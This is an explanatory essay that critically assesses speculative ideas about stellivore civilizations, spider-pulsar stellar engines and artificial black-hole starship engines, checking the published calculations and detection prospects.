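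In his 2025 slides, Vidal raises the possibility of "foreknowledge" in X-ray binaries, because their behaviour early in an outburst is related to how fast they later accrete. The disc instability model could explain this without foreknowledge, because much of the gas is already in the disc when the outburst begins, and the amount stored could affect both the early behaviour and the later accretion rate.

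Vidal and Kadian expect to be accused of using aliens to fill gaps in astrophysics. They reply that even 200 unexplained observations would not prove anything, and that long-standing problems only justify building astrobiological models and comparing their predictions with those of astrophysics. They add that physics can describe anything, alive or not, but that describing Albert Einstein correctly as 172 centimetres tall would miss everything interesting about him. This is a fair defence of trying the idea. But biology explains much about Einstein that his height does not, while the stellivore hypothesis has so far mostly reinterpreted existing observations.

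The comparison with candles and geysers leads to the same problem. Vidal and Kadian answer that a candle cannot switch itself on and off, and that it stops for good when the wax runs out. They concede that basic models of accreting binaries resemble models of a geyser. The disc instability model certainly does, since the disc fills, crosses a threshold, empties and refills. They expect extra feedback loops, and the obvious place to look for them is in how the system handles information, but they acknowledge that nearly all of Miller's information-processing functions are "crucially missing" from their evidence. This gap is serious because the civilization is supposed to have turned itself into something like an extremely dense computer.

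### Pulsars as beacons and engines

Timing is the only information function that Vidal and Kadian say they can identify. It depends on millisecond pulsars, which are neutron stars that accretion has spun up to hundreds of turns a second. Vidal (2017), in *Pulsar Positioning System*, proposes testing whether somebody engineered them as a navigation system. Astronomers could check whether the pulsars' distribution across the galaxy suits navigation, whether their pulses are synchronized and whether the pulses contain information. Any of these checks might yield evidence of engineering, but usefulness alone is not evidence, since sailors have long navigated by natural stars. Vidal and Kadian also say that the system would be valuable even if it were natural.

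Spider pulsars offer a more specific test. In these binaries, a millisecond pulsar's radiation and wind boil gas off a close, light companion. Astronomers call them black widows if the companion has less than a tenth of the Sun's mass, and redbacks if it is heavier. More than 100 are known, according to the catalogue *SpiderCat* (2025).

Vidal (2024), in *The Spider Stellar Engine*, suggests that some of these binaries are stellivores moving to a new star. The civilization would live on the neutron star and use its nearly exhausted companion as propellant. Heating the companion at the same point in each orbit would send gas out in one direction and push the pair in the other, and the civilization could steer by changing that point.

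Such an engine would barely accelerate PSR J1959+2048, the first black widow discovered. Using a measured gas speed of 2,050 kilometres a second and an estimated evaporation rate, Vidal calculates that 10.7 million years of thrust would change the pair's speed by 1 metre a second. He notes that these inputs are poorly known. He also predicts that astronomers will find spider pulsars whose evaporation rate changes by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as they speed up or slow down.

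Vidal extrapolated the motion of PSR J1959+2048 and found that it might pass close to another star in about 420 years. If the pulsar is heading there to feed, he expects it to eventually match its target's motion across the sky. Their motions now differ by about 32 thousandths of an arcsecond a year. Even at a distance of 3,300 light-years, which is less than the usual estimates for this pulsar, that is a difference of about 150 kilometres a second. The most powerful version of Vidal's engine, which expels gas at three quarters of the speed of light, could change the binary's speed by only about 13 metres a second in 420 years. Vidal suggests that a magnetic sail could help it brake, but does not estimate how much.

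The encounter may not happen. The two objects are now about 13 arcseconds apart on the sky, which would be a fraction of a light-year if they were equally far away. If either distance were wrong by 10 percent, they would be hundreds of light-years apart. Distances to spider pulsars are often much less certain than that. *A Gaia view of the optical and X-ray luminosities* (2023) found that Gaia distances to these systems were on average 40 percent larger than distances from radio data. Vidal acknowledges the uncertainty for both objects, and a chance alignment is the more likely explanation.

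For another of Vidal's candidates, PSR J1641+8049, a 2018 paper gave a motion across the sky of 39 thousandths of an arcsecond a year, and a 2023 paper gave about 2. The drop could look like sharp braking, but Vidal says the use of different telescopes probably accounts for at least part of it. The telescopes probably account for nearly all of it, because a real change that large within a few years would need about a million times the acceleration his best engine could provide.

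A single pulsar is weak evidence in any case. Vidal predicts more generally that fast-moving binaries should head towards nearby stars and have lighter companions than slow ones, because their food is running out. He, Nilipour, Hoang and Johnson presented a test at a 2023 symposium, using Gaia data on spider pulsars. Vidal and Kadian call such observations "consistent" with energy-seeking behaviour, but they report no sample size, control group or statistical significance. Many stars lie in almost any direction, so the test would need to show that spider pulsars approach stars more often than comparable pulsars do, or more often than they would if their directions were shuffled.

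The prediction about companions has some support, since black widows move faster on average than redbacks. Vidal suggests that they are easier to accelerate because they have less propellant to carry. But the neutron star makes up most of the mass in both types of binary, and in his figures a typical black widow is only about 16 percent lighter than a typical redback. He also expects black widows to be slowing down because they have little propellant left, so he could explain either a fast black widow or a slow one.

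*Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars* (2026), a broader search, has little bearing on spider pulsars. It looked for persistent sideways acceleration among 406,984 stars within about 650 light-years, but it covered nearly the whole sample only for accelerations of about $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ metres per second squared, about 260,000 times what Vidal's best engine could produce.

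Readers of the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams questioned the motive for such journeys in comments on its article *Star Harvest* (2024), a sympathetic account of the engine. One argued that a civilization could remove mass from its star to make it last longer and collect its light with a Dyson swarm. Vidal replied that accreting the removed gas would provide far more energy, and that civilizations content with less should be rare or "easily outcompeted". The reader answered that growth must slow anyway, because no civilization can reach new stars faster than light, and that small red stars can shine for trillions of years.

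## Crane and Westmoreland's black-hole engines, and whether they could be made or seen

Spider pulsars would make very slow starships, whereas Crane and Westmoreland wanted an engine that could take people to another star within a lifetime. They start with the radiation shielding a crew would need in deep space, equivalent to about two feet of lead. This would weigh 400 tonnes even for a small capsule, so they consider ships of many thousands of tonnes.

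Nuclear fuel releases less than 1 percent of its mass as energy, so a starship powered by it would have to carry thousands of times its payload in fuel. Antimatter would release far more, but accelerators convert less than one ten-millionth of the energy they use into antimatter, and a leak would destroy the ship. A small black hole eventually turns all its mass into radiation, and its own gravity holds it together.

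### Which sizes would be useful

Two formulas give the radius $R$ of a non-rotating black hole of mass $M$ and its temperature $T$:

$$R = \frac{2GM}{c^2}, \qquad kT = \frac{\hbar c}{4\pi R}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The rest follows roughly from these. A hot surface radiates in proportion to its area and to the fourth power of its temperature, so the power varies as $R^2 \times 1/R^4$, or $1/R^2$. The lifetime is the stored energy, which is proportional to $R$, divided by the power, so it varies as $R^3$. A hole of half the radius has half the mass, four times the power and an eighth of the lifetime.

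Crane and Westmoreland calculate the power with a fuller formula that counts the many kinds of particle a very hot hole emits. For a hole of 3 attometres, it gives over 150 times as much power as the simple formula for a glowing surface. The table shows three of their examples. A petawatt is $10^{15}$ watts. The last column gives a separate calculation of how long each hole would take to accelerate itself to a tenth of the speed of light if all its energy left as a perfectly directed beam of light.

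| Radius | Mass | Power | Lifetime | Time to reach a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 attometres | 606,000 tonnes | 160 petawatts | 3.5 years | About 1 year |
| 2.7 attometres | 1.82 million tonnes | 17 petawatts | About 100 years | About 31 years |
| 10 attometres | 6.73 million tonnes | 1.1 petawatts | About 5,000 years | About 1,700 years |

Crane and Westmoreland's most optimistic times are much shorter, at 20 days for the first hole and 1.5 years for the second. They calculate these by dividing the kinetic energy by the power. But light carries little momentum for its energy, so even an ideal beam would put only about 5 percent of the energy into the hole's motion. They also consider an efficiency of 5 percent, at which the 100-year hole is still useful. A ship as heavy as the hole would double the time to about 60 years.

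The largest hole in the table is clearly too weak. The smallest would last just long enough for the fastest trip to Alpha Centauri that people could tolerate, which takes 3.5 years of the travellers' own time at 1 g, but it could accelerate itself at only about 0.1 g. Crane and Westmoreland settle on a range of roughly 1 to 6 attometres.

The energy needed to make such a hole is large but plausible for a civilization that can use much of its star's light. In less than half a second, the Sun emits enough energy to make a 2-million-tonne hole. A perfectly efficient solar panel 370 kilometres on each side, orbiting a million kilometres from the Sun, would collect enough energy in a year to make a 2.2-attometre hole.

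### The four machines

The first machine, the generator, is a spherical gamma-ray laser that fires inward at a single point. Crane and Westmoreland chose light because any number of photons can occupy the same space, while electrons and neutrons resist compression. They assume a nuclear laser could turn about a thousandth of its mass into radiation. At that efficiency, the generator would need about a billion tonnes of lasing material, in a structure with the mass of a small asteroid.

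If the wavelength of the light has to be as small as the hole, the photons need energies of 210 to 1,240 GeV. (One GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.) Crane and Westmoreland hope that the light's own gravity would help focus it, in which case 3 to 16 GeV might be enough. But changes inside a nucleus release at most tens of millions of electronvolts, about a hundredth of the lowest figure, and Crane and Westmoreland do not explain how a nuclear laser could produce photons with so much more energy. The light would also have to travel equal distances to within about an attometre, but nuclei in a solid jitter by millions of times that distance, even near absolute zero.

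The second machine is the drive. A curved mirror would send the hole's radiation out behind the ship, but nobody knows how to reflect gamma rays of such high energy. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, in a 2019 essay for Centauri Dreams, calls such a mirror "science fiction". Crane and Westmoreland suggest steering only the charged particles, which would reduce thrust, or adding a layer of matter that absorbs the gamma rays and glows with ordinary light a mirror can reflect, which would make the ship heavier.

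The ship also has to take the hole with it. In Crane and Westmoreland's most optimistic design, beams of matter strike the hole from behind, pushing it forward and replacing the mass it loses. The 100-year hole loses 189 grams a second, and its radius is about 300 times smaller than a proton's. If it captures particles as classical relativity predicts, a beam moving near the speed of light would have to be nearly 20 million times as dense as an atomic nucleus to replace that mass. They suggest using a cluster of holes as a larger target.

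Hawking had already proposed the third machine, a power plant in which a shell around the hole absorbs the radiation and drives heat engines. The fourth uses several holes to charge the laser that makes new ones. This system could run indefinitely on water or dust if the holes can be fed. Otherwise, a hole can return only the energy used to make it, so it would work as a battery and the fourth machine would produce no net energy.

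### Whether light can form a black hole

In classical relativity, a collapsing shell of light can form a black hole called a kugelblitz. In *No black holes from light*, Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024) added the Schwinger effect, a quantum process in which an electric field stronger than about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ volts per metre creates pairs of electrons and positrons from empty space. Enough light to form a 1-attometre hole would have a field of about $10^{45}$ volts per metre. The pairs would fly out at almost the speed of light and carry the energy away.

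Their model has light flowing steadily into a sphere. As the field grows, the losses rise faster than the stored energy, until they equal the inflow and the field stops growing. A hole can form only if the field gets strong enough before that happens, which requires a total power of at least

$$P \gtrsim R \times 10^{84}\ \text{W/m}$$

For a 1-attometre hole, this is $10^{66}$ watts, while the brightest quasars produce about $10^{41}$ watts. The result covers radii from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{8}$ metres, which includes every hole that Crane and Westmoreland consider.

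Loeb (2024), in *Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"*, answered that light can form black holes in other conditions. Just after the Big Bang, particle pairs annihilated as fast as they appeared, so dense regions of radiation could collapse. Dilute light can also collapse if there is enough of it. Room-temperature radiation filling today's universe would exceed the density needed for collapse by a factor of about 30,000, without creating any pairs. Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"*, correctly pointed out that both cases lie outside the conditions they had studied. Neither case would help anyone build an engine.

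The steady model may not apply to a laser that fires once. Suppose the energy of a 1-attometre hole, about $6 \times 10^{25}$ joules, arrives in the time light takes to travel the hole's radius. The power is then about $10^{52}$ watts, and it is the same for a hole of any size because the energy and the travel time both grow in proportion to the radius. The model assumes a much slower build-up, and Álvarez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at around $10^{51}$ watts. Their figure of $10^{66}$ watts is therefore far outside the range where the model works. Their calculation shows that steady focusing fails, but not what a single sudden pulse would do.

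Speed alone probably would not keep the pulse from losing its energy to pairs. According to their loss formula, pairs in a field strong enough to make the hole would remove all the energy in less than a millionth of the travel time. The formula is unreliable in such conditions because the pairs would weaken the field that creates them, but the estimated loss is so fast that even a large error probably would not change the conclusion.

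The direction of the light may matter more. A flat wave whose photons all travel the same way creates no electron-positron pairs, however intense it is. *Light Black Holes from Light* (Page 2025) describes two flat pulses approaching head-on. If the pulses are much shorter than the radius of the future hole, enough energy can get inside that radius before the pulses overlap. The horizon forms first and traps any pairs that appear later.

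In Page's worked example, the hole's radius is 24 times the length of a pulse. For a 1-attometre hole, that ratio would require photons of roughly 5,000 GeV, well above the energies Crane and Westmoreland hoped to use. Their converging sphere also brings light together from many directions, which Page's arrangement avoids. Page presents the scheme as possible in principle but agrees it is highly implausible in practice.

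Blas, Cardoso and Ezquiaga (2024), in *Can black holes be formed by focusing radiation?*, separately object that two colliding beams would each need about $9 \times 10^{51}$ watts, which may be more than any single source can produce. Merging black holes peak at about $4 \times 10^{50}$ watts. But Blas and colleagues accept that enough sources together could form a black hole, and Crane and Westmoreland's laser would have a vast number of small emitters.

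Álvarez Domínguez (2025) revised the 2024 calculation in a doctoral thesis, *Quantization of Charged Fields in the Presence of Intense Electromagnetic Fields*. The calculated loss rate doubled because the earlier version had counted only the antiparticles. The thesis introduces the result as "highly implausible", where the paper used "impossible", but its conclusions still rule out kugelblitze across the same range of sizes.

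### Other ways to get a small black hole

The objection applies only to light. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, expect builders of microscopic holes to collide particles at extreme energies, because matter brought together gently would resist collapse. A 1-attometre hole has the mass of about $4 \times 10^{35}$ neutrons, each hundreds of times wider than the hole. Nobody has shown how to pack that much matter into so small a space.

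Zubrin proposes making a much smaller hole and firing it into a block of steel, where he expects it to grow. He gives a 1,000-kilogram hole a lifetime of about 8 microseconds, but the formula he starts from gives about 0.08 microseconds, in which light travels 25 metres. The hole would be so small that, moving at nearly the speed of light, it would have less than one chance in a trillion of swallowing a single particle before it evaporated.

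A civilization might also find a black hole left over from the early universe. One that formed at the right size for a starship would have vanished long ago. One that is the right size today must have formed much heavier and be in roughly the last century of a life of nearly 14 billion years. Heavier survivors would make better power plants than engines. A hole of 500 million tonnes would give off about 40 gigawatts for some 10 billion years. Astronomers have not detected any black holes left over from the early universe.

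### What a search could find

Crane and Westmoreland suggest looking for gamma rays, but warn that an efficient ship with a narrow exhaust beam might be extremely hard to detect. They also suggest looking for gravitational waves at nuclear frequencies, which are much higher than existing detectors can register, and propose building small detectors to find them.

At such high frequencies, however, the energy would arrive in a few high-energy gravitons, the quanta of gravity. Their lower estimate of the emission implies that fewer than one graviton would cross each square metre in 500 years at a distance of one light-year from a 1-attometre hole. Their upper estimate is about a thousand times higher, but almost every graviton would pass through a detector without interacting.

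*Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations Using Gamma Ray Telescopes* (Crane 2019) describes a more distinctive signal. A ship accelerating away from Earth would point its exhaust back at us, and the redshift of its gamma rays would grow by about 1 percent a year. A ship slowing down on its way here would show a blueshift that shrank at a similar rate. Natural sources should not change speed so steadily. However, an unfed hole gets hotter over time, which for a hole with a 100-year lifetime would initially cancel about a third of the growing redshift.

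Crane calculates that current telescopes might detect a ship within 100 light-years if its beam covered one square light-year on reaching Earth. He gets a flux of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ photons per square metre per second, above a detection threshold of about $10^{-7}$, but his own inputs give only about $10^{-8}$, which is below it. A narrower beam would be brighter but less likely to hit Earth. Even the beam he assumes would have only about one chance in 126,000 of reaching us if it were pointed at random from 100 light-years away.

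Crane cites only one search, which looked for ships powered by antimatter. M. J. Harris used data from the orbiting gamma-ray telescope EGRET and reported a negative result in 2001, which Crane considers inconclusive. The result has little bearing on black-hole ships because their gamma rays would have a different range of energies. Crane suggests that the data for a proper test may already exist, since astronomers know of hundreds of very energetic gamma-ray sources in the galaxy and have no explanation for more than half of them.

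Zubrin thinks artificial suns would be easier to find than ships, because they could shine permanently and in all directions. Each would be a 100,000-tonne black hole inside a graphite shell 40 kilometres in radius, which would absorb the hole's gamma rays and glow at about 3,000 K. From an orbit about 3,000 kilometres up, it could light and warm a frozen world the size of Mars. It would look like a dim red star, but its apparent motion as the Earth circled the Sun would show that it was much too close to be one.

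Zubrin also wrongly accuses Crane and Westmoreland of overstating the power of their holes by a factor of 50. His formula leaves out most of the particles that such a hot hole would emit. By their figures, his 100,000-tonne hole would be about 60 times too bright and would last less than two weeks unless it were fed. A hole seven times heavier would produce the amount of light he wants.

He estimates that the Hubble Space Telescope could see one of these suns from about 50 light-years away. He assumes that Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is a million times as powerful as the artificial sun, but the real ratio is closer to 6 million. The corrected ratio reduces the range to less than 20 light-years. Hubble can detect anything so faint only in its deepest exposures, which cover a tiny part of the sky.

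Dvali and Osmanov propose using black holes as quantum computers, which would suit a machine civilization better. They argue that nothing of the same size can store more information. Reading that information takes about as long as the hole takes to lose half its mass, so small holes are much faster to read. Merging $n$ holes into one would multiply their total storage by $n$ but the reading time by $n^3$. They therefore expect advanced civilizations to use many tiny holes.

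A black hole that took one second to read would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes. Making it would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week. Most of its neutrinos would have energies of around 48,000 GeV, and they would escape even if the builders blocked everything else.

Dvali and Osmanov estimate that IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, could detect the combined emission if the galaxy contained at least 2,500 Type II civilizations, each devoting a whole star's power to these computers. About 42,000 of them would account for all the neutrinos above 30,000 GeV that IceCube has observed. These estimates depend on generous assumptions, and the neutrinos can be explained without civilizations.

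The computers would also use a great deal of energy. A black hole that lasts one second could hold about $5 \times 10^{28}$ bits and would contain about $10^{23}$ joules, or 2 microjoules per bit. That is nearly $10^{17}$ times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 K. Unless the builders could recapture most of the radiation, they would have to value speed and compactness far more than energy.

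### New universes as a motive

The engine proposal began with the physicist Lee Smolin's suggestion that every black hole gives rise to a new universe, whose physical laws differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes whose laws produce many stars, and therefore many black holes, would have the most offspring and, over many generations, become the most common.

Crane wanted to include life in this process. If successful civilizations make black holes, universes that allow civilizations have extra offspring, which might explain why physical laws seem favourable to life. Crane called this the meduso-anthropic principle. It led him to ask whether anyone could make a black hole and what it would be good for.

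A civilization that captured a natural black hole, including a stellivore feeding on one, would not change the number of universes, so it would give life-friendly laws no advantage. Making small artificial black holes could give those laws a large advantage if each hole produced a universe. The Sun has too little mass to leave a black hole when it dies, but its light carries enough energy to make about two 2-million-tonne holes every second.

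In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal suggests that intelligent life might deliberately produce new universes and influence their laws, a related idea he calls cosmological artificial selection. In Crane's version, civilizations would make black holes for energy and travel, and the new universes would be a side effect.

Crane and Westmoreland say that the principle is at least falsifiable, since it would fail if artificial black holes were impossible or useless. The kugelblitz result rules out, or nearly rules out, their preferred method, but proving that no method can work would be much harder. They also acknowledge that their feasibility study is far from a proof of the principle, and that black holes may not create universes.
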